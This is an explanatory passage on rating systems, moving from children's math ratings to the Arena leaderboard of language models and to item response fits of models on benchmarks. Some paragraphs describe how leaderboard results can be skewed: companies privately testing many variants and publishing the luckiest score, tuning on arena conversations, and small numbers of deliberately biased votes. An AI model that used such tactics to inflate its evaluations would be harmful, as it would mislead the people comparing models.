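If a child's subtraction rating has risen by half a logit since last year, the child may have learned something, or the scale may have moved. Before the paired updates were introduced, item drift could hide learning completely. If the average item rating falls by 4.5 points a year, as it did in the game above, a child who improves by 1 point will appear to lose 3.5.

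Comparing children on the same day avoids this problem, because drift affects them all alike. Prowise Learn shows children a score from 0 to 1000 that compares them with their peers, with about 300 expected at the end of grade 3. Drift does not affect these scores if the norms come from the same period as the ratings. A teacher can also subtract the average item rating from the child's rating on each date, which removes the drift of the average but not the growth in spread.

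In Math Garden today, random fluctuation matters more than either. At the minimum K of 0.2, a child's rating has a typical error of about 0.3 logits, so two ratings taken months apart will typically differ by 0.45 logits, or nearly half a logit, even if the child has learned nothing.

Hofman and colleagues describe a child who answered 1,116 subtraction items. The child's Urnings rating, the estimated chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, climbed towards 0.8 in the first 300 answers and then fell back to about 0.7. The margin of error at 0.7 was about ±0.16, so a teacher would have had no good reason to conclude that the child had forgotten anything.

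### The limits of watching a live system

Nobody can calculate the error in a child's rating without knowing the child's true ability. A good fit between predicted and observed success is weaker evidence of accurate ratings than it seems, because the platform chooses items on which the child should succeed 60% to 90% of the time. Within that range, matching errors in the ratings of children and items cancel out, as they did in the simulations.

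Prowise Learn also influences what children practise by recommending games partly according to where they lag behind. Children who get bored leave, and researchers often study only frequent players. Hofman and colleagues kept children with at least 270 answers, and Hofman, Jansen and colleagues started from those with more than 1,500. Growth among these children may not be typical of the rest.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret because the two scoring rules applied in different years, and the children, items and devices may have changed too. Of the three changes in the 2025 paper, only the K-factor change had an A/B test. Such a test can show which setting predicts answers better, but not which gives more accurate ability estimates.

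Long records reveal failures of the Rasch model that data simulated from the model cannot. One child whom Hofman, Jansen and colleagues followed for 15 weeks could solve 64 × 100 but still made mistakes in the ordinary multiplication tables, which have lower difficulty ratings. Vermeiren and colleagues describe how, when many children learn a trick for items like 64 × 100, those items become steadily easier and the rest become harder, until whole groups of items drift apart in difficulty and some children never see the harder ones. Prowise Learn now labels similar items and spaces them out so that children don't meet several in a row and discover the trick.

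## Elo ratings of AI models from head-to-head votes

A released AI model usually stays the same, unlike a child on a learning platform, whose rating has to change as the child learns. The best-known ranking of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Each vote counts as a match between the two models, so the site needs no questions with known answers.

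Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first Elo leaderboard after about a week of voting. Arena (2026) lists 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard as of 22 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

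### Why the operators gave up online Elo

At first the site updated both models' ratings after every vote, as in chess. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, reported in a December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, that the ratings varied considerably and that it could not find a K that kept them stable and also let new models climb quickly. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

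Choosing a constant K was hard because a smaller K makes ratings more precise but slower to adjust. The formulas give a typical error of about 37 points when K is 16, however many votes the model has, while a joint fit would reach the same precision with 86 votes. Cutting the error to 5 points would require a K of 0.3, and a new model would then need about 2,300 votes to close 63% of the gap between its starting rating and its true strength.

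LMSYS first shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each and summarized the results. This gave stable ratings, but the ratings varied too much between orders for their spread to serve as a confidence interval, because it included the noise that online Elo adds. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model and fitted it to all the votes by maximum likelihood.

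LMSYS gave two ways in which rating language models differs from rating chess players. The site has every vote on record, so it doesn't need to update ratings one vote at a time. Most models also never change, so a vote from six months ago is as informative as one from today, and Elo wastes information by discounting older votes. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, so the main gains were more stable ratings and better confidence intervals.

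Models sometimes change, because a company can alter a model it hosts without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore began to rate dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that gives the older version a 57% chance of winning a vote. The site had replaced the March version with the June one, so the gap might have come from differences in prompts and voters. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes, and it was still doing well after 1,000 of them.

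*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses a Bradley–Terry fit because online Elo ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons.

### How votes become a score

The fit is a logistic regression with one row per vote. Each row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, and the coefficients are the strengths in logits. Arena's scores use the chess scale, so one logit is 174 points. A gap of 100 points means the higher model should win 64% of the votes between the two, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), whose ratings copy Arena's method. Arena set the level of the scale by fixing an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025).

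A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. On a leaderboard from late 2026, Arena rated the first model 1526 and another Google model 1497, a gap of 29 points. In the version that leaves out ties, the ratings were 1550 and 1514, a gap of 36 points. Roughly a quarter of the votes for these models were ties, and including them shrinks the gaps by nearly the same proportion. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1,795,852 Arena votes, found that ratings with and without ties correlated at 0.999, so ties barely affect the ranking.

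People also prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena's style control adds the difference in style to the regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θA − θB + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here p is the chance that A wins, and the fit estimates γ, the effect of style, together with the models' strengths. Suppose A's answers are always longer than B's, the extra length adds 0.2 to A's log-odds of winning, and A wins 55% of their votes. The log-odds of 55% are 0.2, so style accounts for the whole advantage and the two models get the same rating. The style-controlled ranking has been the default since May 2025. However, a longer answer may be better because it contains more, and the regression would then attribute some of that quality to style.

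Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further corrections. In 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models. In these votes, users favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Since May 2026 the regression has included an input for each bias. Arena also drops repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It excludes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns.

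Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight in its fit to pairings that occur often. Voters' preferences depend on the opponent and the prompt in ways the Bradley–Terry model does not capture, so without these weights an AI model's score would depend partly on which opponents it met. If Bradley–Terry described voters perfectly, uneven pairings would affect only the precision of the ratings. Arena acknowledges that the weights widen the confidence intervals.

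### How many votes a ranking needs

When two models are equally strong, the rating gap estimated from n votes between them has a standard error of 2/√n logits, or 347/√n Elo points, the same as for n answers to an evenly matched item. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points. A 95% margin of ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes.

In a pool of hundreds of models, any two are rarely paired directly, so the fit compares them mostly through shared opponents. If each has n votes against the rest of the pool, each rating has a standard error of about 347/√n, and the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of about 491/√n.

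| Votes for each model | Standard error of a rating, in points | 95% margin of a rating | 95% margin of the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±22 | ±30 |
| 4,600 | 5.1 | ±10 | ±14 |
| 9,300 | 3.6 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 25,000 | 2.2 | ±4 | ±6 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | ±2 | ±3 |

Estimating the rating gap between two models to a given precision takes about twice as many votes per model when the votes are spread across many opponents as when the two are matched directly, but each vote helps place both models relative to all the others. With 100 models, 9,300 votes per model comes to 465,000 votes, since each vote involves two models. Testing all 4,950 pairs directly to the same precision would take about 23 million. Lopsided pairings are less useful, and when two models are 200 points apart, reaching the same precision takes about 37% more votes than when they are evenly matched.

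The published margins are close to these figures. On the late-2026 leaderboard, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of ±10 and one with 84,375 had ±3, while the formula gives ±10.4 and ±2.3. Arena calculates single-category leaderboards from fewer votes, and the leader of one was rated 1564±25 after 605 votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears, which gives a margin of about ±22.

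These margins are large compared with the gaps between the top text models. In the early September 2026 ranking in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, the first ten text models were within 15 points of one another, so the first would beat the tenth in only 52% of votes. The first and third were 3 points apart. Reducing the margin on that gap to 3 points would take about 100,000 votes for each model, but they had 27,189 and 2,906. On the same week's leaderboard for building websites, the first model led the third by 109 points, which means it would win 65% of votes between them, and about 1,200 votes for the leader were enough to separate them.

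Arena now shows a rank spread beside each model's rank, running from its best possible rank to its worst. Arena defines the best as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. The leader, at 1526±10, had an interval that started at 1516. The intervals of the models at 1522±5 and 1511±6 both extended above 1516, so the leader's spread was 1 to 3.

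### Modelling the voters

In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared online Elo with a joint fit on Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023. They kept only people who had voted at least 50 times, which left 42 voters, 20 models and 4,321 votes. In predicting votes, Elo had an AUC of 0.749 and the joint fit had 0.750. The near-tie is unsurprising because they averaged Elo over 1,000 shuffled orderings of the votes, which removes most of its dependence on order.

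The two methods still disagreed about some similar models. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the joint fit ranked Vicuna higher. Their direct matches did not show which was stronger, and both had beaten stronger models equally often, but Vicuna had lost less often to both strong and weak models. Liu and colleagues attribute Elo's ranking to the excessive weight it gave Koala's many wins over weak opponents.

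The am-ELO method also estimates an ability, a, for each voter, which multiplies the gap between the two models' ratings. The chance that a voter prefers model A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θA − θB))). If A is one logit stronger, a voter with a = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a voter with a = 0.2 only 55% of the time. A voter with a negative a tends to prefer the weaker model. Estimating voter ability raised the AUC to 0.758. In tests that corrupted the votes of up to half the voters, am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those of the other methods, and nearly all of the corrupted voters received a negative ability.

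The method measures how much a voter agrees with everyone else, not how well they judge. Someone who sincerely prefers short answers could look like a careless voter, and removing such people would make the ranking steadier but less representative. The method also needs many votes per person. The original data came from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters passed the threshold.

### First place can depend on two votes

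Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to check that the order has changed.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
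| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another and into first place. Both votes were losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a rating in proportion to r − p, the result minus the predicted probability of winning. Still, one upset among a model's 2,000 votes shifts its rating by only about 0.4 points, while the rating's standard error is nearly 9. If two votes could swap the models, they were almost tied, and the confidence intervals would already have shown that first place was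 undecided.

The test is also a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter. Huang and colleagues also found arenas where one model held first place alone even after allowing for confidence intervals, but lost that status when they removed a small fraction of the votes. They attribute the robustness of MT-bench to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them.

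Deliberately biased votes are a separate problem. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of such votes could change which models rank at the top. The filters in Arena's changelog are partly a defense against them.

### Private testing and unequal sampling

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favoring large companies. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They combined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. They counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and found that the site published a score only for the version a company chose to release.

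Picking the best of several scores inflates the winning score, because luck helps decide which one wins. If 27 identical variants each had 1,000 votes, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, it would be 14 points too high. In its reply, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points in the second case and said it would vanish as new votes came in.

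Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in the paper's summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text. Arena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. Gains of that size require variants whose scores differ by much more than sampling error, so part of the gain would be real, because the company would have found a variant that voters prefer.

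The researchers also tested the site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, as Arena replied. Even so, a company with two attempts could publish the luckier score. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

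Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that the operators' first response didn't address the main point, that companies could leave their worse scores unpublished. Under the April 2026 policy they still can, because a provider may withdraw an unreleased model and Arena reports its results only to the provider. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes can correct a lucky score, but they don't reveal how many variants the company tried.

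Companies also receive the conversations in which their models took part. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures of training data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data from the arena. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena prompts with an AI judge, was 23.5% with no arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not representative of the live site. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do better on arena-style prompts, but it does not measure how much this would raise the model's arena rating.

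Companies received very uneven amounts of data. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the votes, against 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. It also disputed the share of open models, putting it at 40.9% and saying the paper had claimed 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), and the two groups total 38.6%.

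Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list. Retiring models can affect the fit, which requires every group of models to have both won and lost against models outside it.

### What one number assumes

A single rating assumes that preferences are transitive, so if model A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* reports that Elo may fail to give a consistent ranking even when the players have one true order, including among players whose ratings seem clearly separated.

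The Elo model also assumes that voters want roughly the same thing. Suppose half the voters are programmers, who prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the other half are writers, who prefer B just as often. The two models get the same rating, although each group has a clear preference. If programmers become 60% of voters, A wins 56% of the votes and moves 42 points ahead, even though neither model has changed.

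Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also simulated four models whose strengths depended on the type of task, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at the halfway point changed the rank of all four, because the retired model's rating reflected only the old mix. Old votes on an unchanged model are therefore as good as new ones only if the voters and prompts also stay the same.

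Separate leaderboards for coding, languages and occupations reduce this problem, but each has fewer votes and wider margins of error. They also cannot show whether the answers are good in absolute terms. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts a vote of "both are bad" as a tie, so a tie between two useless answers affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

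## Rating AI models and benchmark items on one scale

Arena's votes compare models with each other and don't measure the difficulty of visitors' questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, so it can use the classroom design, with models in place of students. Each model plays each item and wins if it answers correctly, and the results can be used to estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties. Most benchmarks report only the proportion of correct answers. A rating scale can also show which items separate the strongest models and estimate a particular model's chance of answering a particular item correctly.

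### Elo-type ratings of models and items

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rated models and items together on six datasets: two of images, one of general knowledge questions, one of programming problems and two of driving. Every model and item started at 1500 chess points with a deviation of 350, and the matches between them ran in random order. The ratings were updated with Glicko, which makes larger changes while a rating is uncertain. For datasets that give partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 replaced the win or loss.

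On ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs for models to label, AlexNet (2012) had a rating of 1586. The best of the 20 models, from 2022, had a rating of 2035, which is 449 points or 2.6 logits higher. On a photograph that AlexNet has a 50% chance of labeling correctly, the newer model would have a 93% chance.

The ratings put the models in almost the same order as their average scores. The rank correlation was at least 0.9985 on every dataset, which with 20 models means that at most one pair of neighbours changed places. Items with lower average scores had higher ratings, and the strength of this correlation ranged from 0.97 to almost 1. The researchers did not report a Rasch fit, but these results suggest that it would have given nearly the same order as the Elo-type ratings. Practically every model attempted every item, and on a full table the Rasch model ranks models and items by their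 average scores.

The distances on the scale are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues grouped items with similar ratings and compared each model's average score in a group with the formula's prediction. The mean gap was 1.7 percentage points for object detection and 6.6 for MMLU, a general knowledge test. The formula doesn't correct for guessing among MMLU's four answer options, which probably explains part of the larger gap. The check also seems to have used the same answers that produced the ratings, so the gaps could be larger on new answers.

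No published study seems to have run both Elo and an IRT fit on the same table of models and items and reported how closely they agree. In *EIP*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) mention that *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) estimated question difficulty with both IRT and Glicko-2, but they do not report how well the two matched. The *AGI-Elo* results suggest that Elo and IRT would agree on the order of the ratings. They could still disagree on the distances between ratings, as they did on students' answers.

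An Elo-style rating does not necessarily account for item difficulty. *DataTrace* (2026) uses Glicko-2 to rate AI agents that look for the root causes of data problems. Every agent and task enters a single rating period at 1500, so the expected score in every match is 50%. An agent's rating therefore depends only on how many tasks it solved, and is its proportion correct converted to a chess scale. *DataTrace* accordingly limits comparisons to agents that had the same tasks, tools, prompt, budget and starting ratings.

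*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, reports ratings on an Elo scale, but its method is close to a Rasch fit. For each question, every model that answered correctly counts as beating every model that answered wrongly, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these results into ratings. This is conditional maximum likelihood with the roles of models and items reversed. If exactly one of two models solves an item, the chance that it was the first depends on their abilities and not on the item's difficulty, so the fit estimates Rasch abilities without estimating any difficulties. The 29 models ranked almost the same as they did by accuracy. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which answered many easy questions correctly but lost to models that solved harder ones. The fit used 633,252 pairwise results, which overstates the evidence because a question that 14 of the 29 models solve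 produces 210 results from only 29 answers.

### Fits by item response theory

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, rates whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a combination of 41 benchmarks, which lets models share a scale even if they never took the same tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

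1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's slope. A Bayesian fit estimates all three quantities at once and gives each model a 90% credible interval. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but between a model at 140 and one at 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The slope depends partly on how much the items vary in difficulty. The score climbs steeply once a model reaches the items' level if they are all about equally hard, and more gradually if their difficulties vary. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* concludes that, with a fixed number of questions, a wide spread of difficulty covers more models but measures each of them less precisely.

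Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, worked with single items. They collected right and wrong answers from 12 models to 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter model,

p = c + (f − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a is the item's discrimination, c is the chance of success by guessing, and f, the feasibility, is the highest chance that even a very strong model can reach. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to produce the abilities and another to produce the four numbers for each item. They fitted it to 60% of the answers and tested its predictions on another 20%.

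| Method | Parameters per item | Answers predicted correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4 | 72.1% | 0.701 |
| Bayesian sampling | 4 | 70.7% | 0.728 |
| Deep-IRT, a neural network | 1 | 79.7% | 0.852 |
| PSN-IRT | 4 | 80.0% | 0.849 |

The conventional fits probably did badly because they had to estimate four parameters from about seven answers per item. The neural network predicted as well with one parameter per item as with four, so discrimination, guessing and feasibility barely improved its predictions. Zhou and colleagues also report that PSN-IRT ranks the models more reliably, with a rank correlation of 1.00 between two halves of the data, compared with 0.97 for maximum likelihood. With 12 models, that difference amounts to one pair out of 66 being ranked in a different order.

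They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, since item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0 while the ability of a top model, DeepSeek-V3, is above 3.0. The fit may exaggerate this gap. If strong models miss an item, the fit can raise the item's difficulty or lower its feasibility, and it is hard to tell from 12 answers which is correct. The three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty also have the three lowest average feasibilities, and across all 11 benchmarks the difficulty ranking is nearly the reverse of the feasibility ranking. The fit may therefore be counting some of the items' difficulty as low feasibility.

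The fit did help to choose items. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of models with a ranking from two sites where people vote. For the strong models, the ranking from all the items differed from the voters' ranking on eight of 21 pairs, while the ranking from the 1,000 items with the most information differed on one. The researchers chose those items using parameters estimated from the same models' answers, so the improvement may be smaller for new models.

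Zhang, Hu and colleagues rate models and questions without a logistic curve. Their method, EIP, resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Each question divides its difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, and each model divides its competency score equally among the questions it failed. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. They applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions and asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. The majority's choice matched EIP's on 90% of pairs, a simple count of failing models on 63%, and a one-parameter IRT fit on 50%.

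The 50% result is no better than chance, and a proper Rasch fit could not produce it. All 30 models answered the same questions, so the Rasch model must order the questions by how many models failed them, just as the simple count does. Either the IRT software stopped too early or the two methods treated tied questions differently. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that EIP is better than IRT.

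EIP also measures ability differently from the Rasch model, under which an AI model with fewer correct answers to the same questions can never rank higher. EIP ranked a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which answered 20.2% of the questions correctly, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30.5%. The small model had solved 5.5% of the hard questions and the larger one 2.4%. Many of the questions were multiple choice, so some of the small model's successes may have been lucky guesses, and EIP gives those extra weight.

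### Few models and thousands of items

A school test has many students and few items, while a benchmark usually has few models and thousands of items. A benchmark therefore gives very precise estimates of the models' abilities but imprecise estimates of the items' difficulties. A difficulty estimated from n models has a standard error of at least 2/√n logits, and the error is larger if some models' abilities are far from the item's difficulty.

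| Data | Models per item | Smallest possible standard error, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, driving | 7 | 0.76 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 0.58 |
| Sun and colleagues, other datasets | 20 | 0.45 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | 30 | 0.37 |
| *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, each half | 500 | 0.09 |

Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. Zhou and colleagues had 41,871 items, so on average at least ten items share each pattern. Any difference between the estimated parameters of two items with the same pattern comes from the training of the network, not from the models' answers.

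Models are also less independent than students. Ten of the 30 models in the EIP study are versions of Qwen, made by Alibaba, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that models of one family get a similar mix of easy, medium and hard questions right at every size. Suppose that any two models' results on an item have a correlation of 0.1 after allowing for ability and difficulty. Thirty models are then worth

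30 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 7.7

independent ones. The smallest possible standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.72 logits, and no number of models would be worth more than ten. Copies also cause trouble when agents play each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding clones of one agent can distort Elo's prediction for two others. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes game-theoretic ratings that clones do not affect.

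Running each of 30 models ten times still gives only 30 examinees, not 300. If a badly worded question misleads one company's models, ten runs will show this more clearly but won't show how other models would answer. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore treats repeated runs as repeated measurements of the same model. The natural way to do this in IRT is to model the number of successes in several tries. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities as well as right-or-wrong responses, which can also give more information per model.

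Repeated runs make it possible to test the Rasch model directly. A student answers an item once, so nobody can observe the student's chance of success on it. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, one can estimate an AI model's chance by asking it the same item many times. If AI model A has a better chance than AI model B on one item, the Rasch model requires A to have a better chance on every item. An AI model that is better than another at mathematics but worse at coding breaks this rule. The test needs some randomness in the answers, because a model that always gives the same answer has a chance of either 0 or 1 on each item. Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched randomness off to make their results reproducible.

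Most of Elo's advantages also do not apply to a benchmark. A run usually produces the full table at once, and the models do not learn from it. Nobody selects items by current ratings, so rating variance inflation cannot arise. The joint fit is also small because, under the Rasch model, items solved by the same number of models have the same difficulty. A table of 30 models therefore needs at most 29 different finite difficulties, however many questions it contains. Running Elo on such a table adds noise from the order of the answers and the choice of K. Sequential updates are more useful when new models and items arrive continuously and each model attempts only some of the items.

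### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that every model passes or every model fails has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of difficulty, just as a student with a perfect score has no finite estimate of ability. Elo always gives a number, but K and the starting value determine it. The table shows the difficulty that different methods give an item failed by all 30 models, each of ability 0.

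| Method | Difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite |
| Elo, K = 0.1, starting at 0 | 1.1 |
| Elo, K = 0.4, starting at 0 | 2.4 |
| Elo, K = 0.4, starting at 1 | 2.6 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 2.4 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 3.5 |

One of the main results in *AGI-Elo*, by Sun and colleagues, is how far the best model is from mastering a dataset, measured by the gap between its rating and that of the hardest item. On ImageNet, the hardest photograph is rated 2390 and the best model 2035, a gap of 355 points. With 50,000 photographs, there are very likely some that all 20 models got wrong. The answers then set no upper limit on how hard the hardest photograph is, and its rating depends on the starting deviation and the number of models. If 20 models rated 1500 all fail an item that starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350, the best estimate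 of its rating is about 2055. With seven models it is about 1915. The gap is therefore better read as a lower bound.

The number of items that every model passes or every model fails depends on which models take part. Zhang, Hu and colleagues excluded these items, which made up only 2% of the questions when all 30 models were included. With only the large models, 58% of the questions were too easy to distinguish between them. With only the small or only the medium-sized models, more than 30% were impossible. Excluding these items does not change the ranking of the models, because every model gets the same result on them. However, an item that every model fails today may be the most informative one for a stronger model next year, unless its answer key is wrong.

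Epoch AI has the same problem with whole benchmarks, because a score of 100% would imply unlimited capability. It counts scores above 99.9% as 99.9% and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

### Single tries and repeated tries near the ceiling

Items that nearly every model passes have finite difficulties but provide little information about the models' abilities. If a model has a 97% chance of passing an item, its answer gives 0.03 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an evenly matched item. Suppose two models each take a benchmark of 500 easy questions once and score 96% and 98%. They differ by only 10 questions, or 0.7 logits with a standard error of almost 0.4, so their order is uncertain.

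A benchmark could instead count a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly five times out of five. If a model with a single-try score of 97% fails the same questions every time, its score stays at 97%. If it has a 97% chance on every question and its tries are independent, its score falls to 0.97^5, or 86%. Unlike a single try, the stricter score therefore distinguishes a model with a few fixed gaps from one that errs at random. For the model that errs at random, the stricter score also gives more information about ability, 0.14 units per question against 0.03, but only because the model answers each question five times. Counting the successes in the five tries would give slightly more, 0.15. Single-try and five-out-of-five scores need separate difficulties, since the fall from 97% to 86% is 1.7 logits.

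### One scale for people and models

Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rates its human contestants with an Elo-type system. It also rates each problem, roughly at the level of a contestant who would solve it half the time. A benchmark built from these problems can place a model among the contestants without estimating difficulty from the results of a handful of models. This works only if problems that are hard for people are hard for models to the same degree.

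People can also take the same test as the models. In one of the driving datasets, Sun and colleagues rated a human expert about 212 points above the best AI model. One person's results on one task cannot show whether the items have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data behind the Epoch approach as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the fit rated average people as more capable than experts in the relevant field. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but hard for models, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. Because the models' failures set the difficulty, the fit gave average people high ability estimates for using common sense.

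Removing eight such benchmarks restored the expected order: average people scored 0.55, educated people from other fields 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts. The new order is not evidence for a single scale, because the lab had removed the benchmarks that did not fit one. Missing data caused part of the original reversal, since most groups had only two to four scores. When the lab assumed that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above average people.

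The lab's later study, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), estimates the ability of each person or model on four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a single scale did. In the summer of 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, around the level of educated non-specialists on long practical tasks and still below experts on abstract puzzles.

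The evidence that one scale is not enough is stronger than the evidence for these exact positions. Only 6% of the pairs of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and the fit did not give a consistent answer until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that newer models tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long practical tasks.
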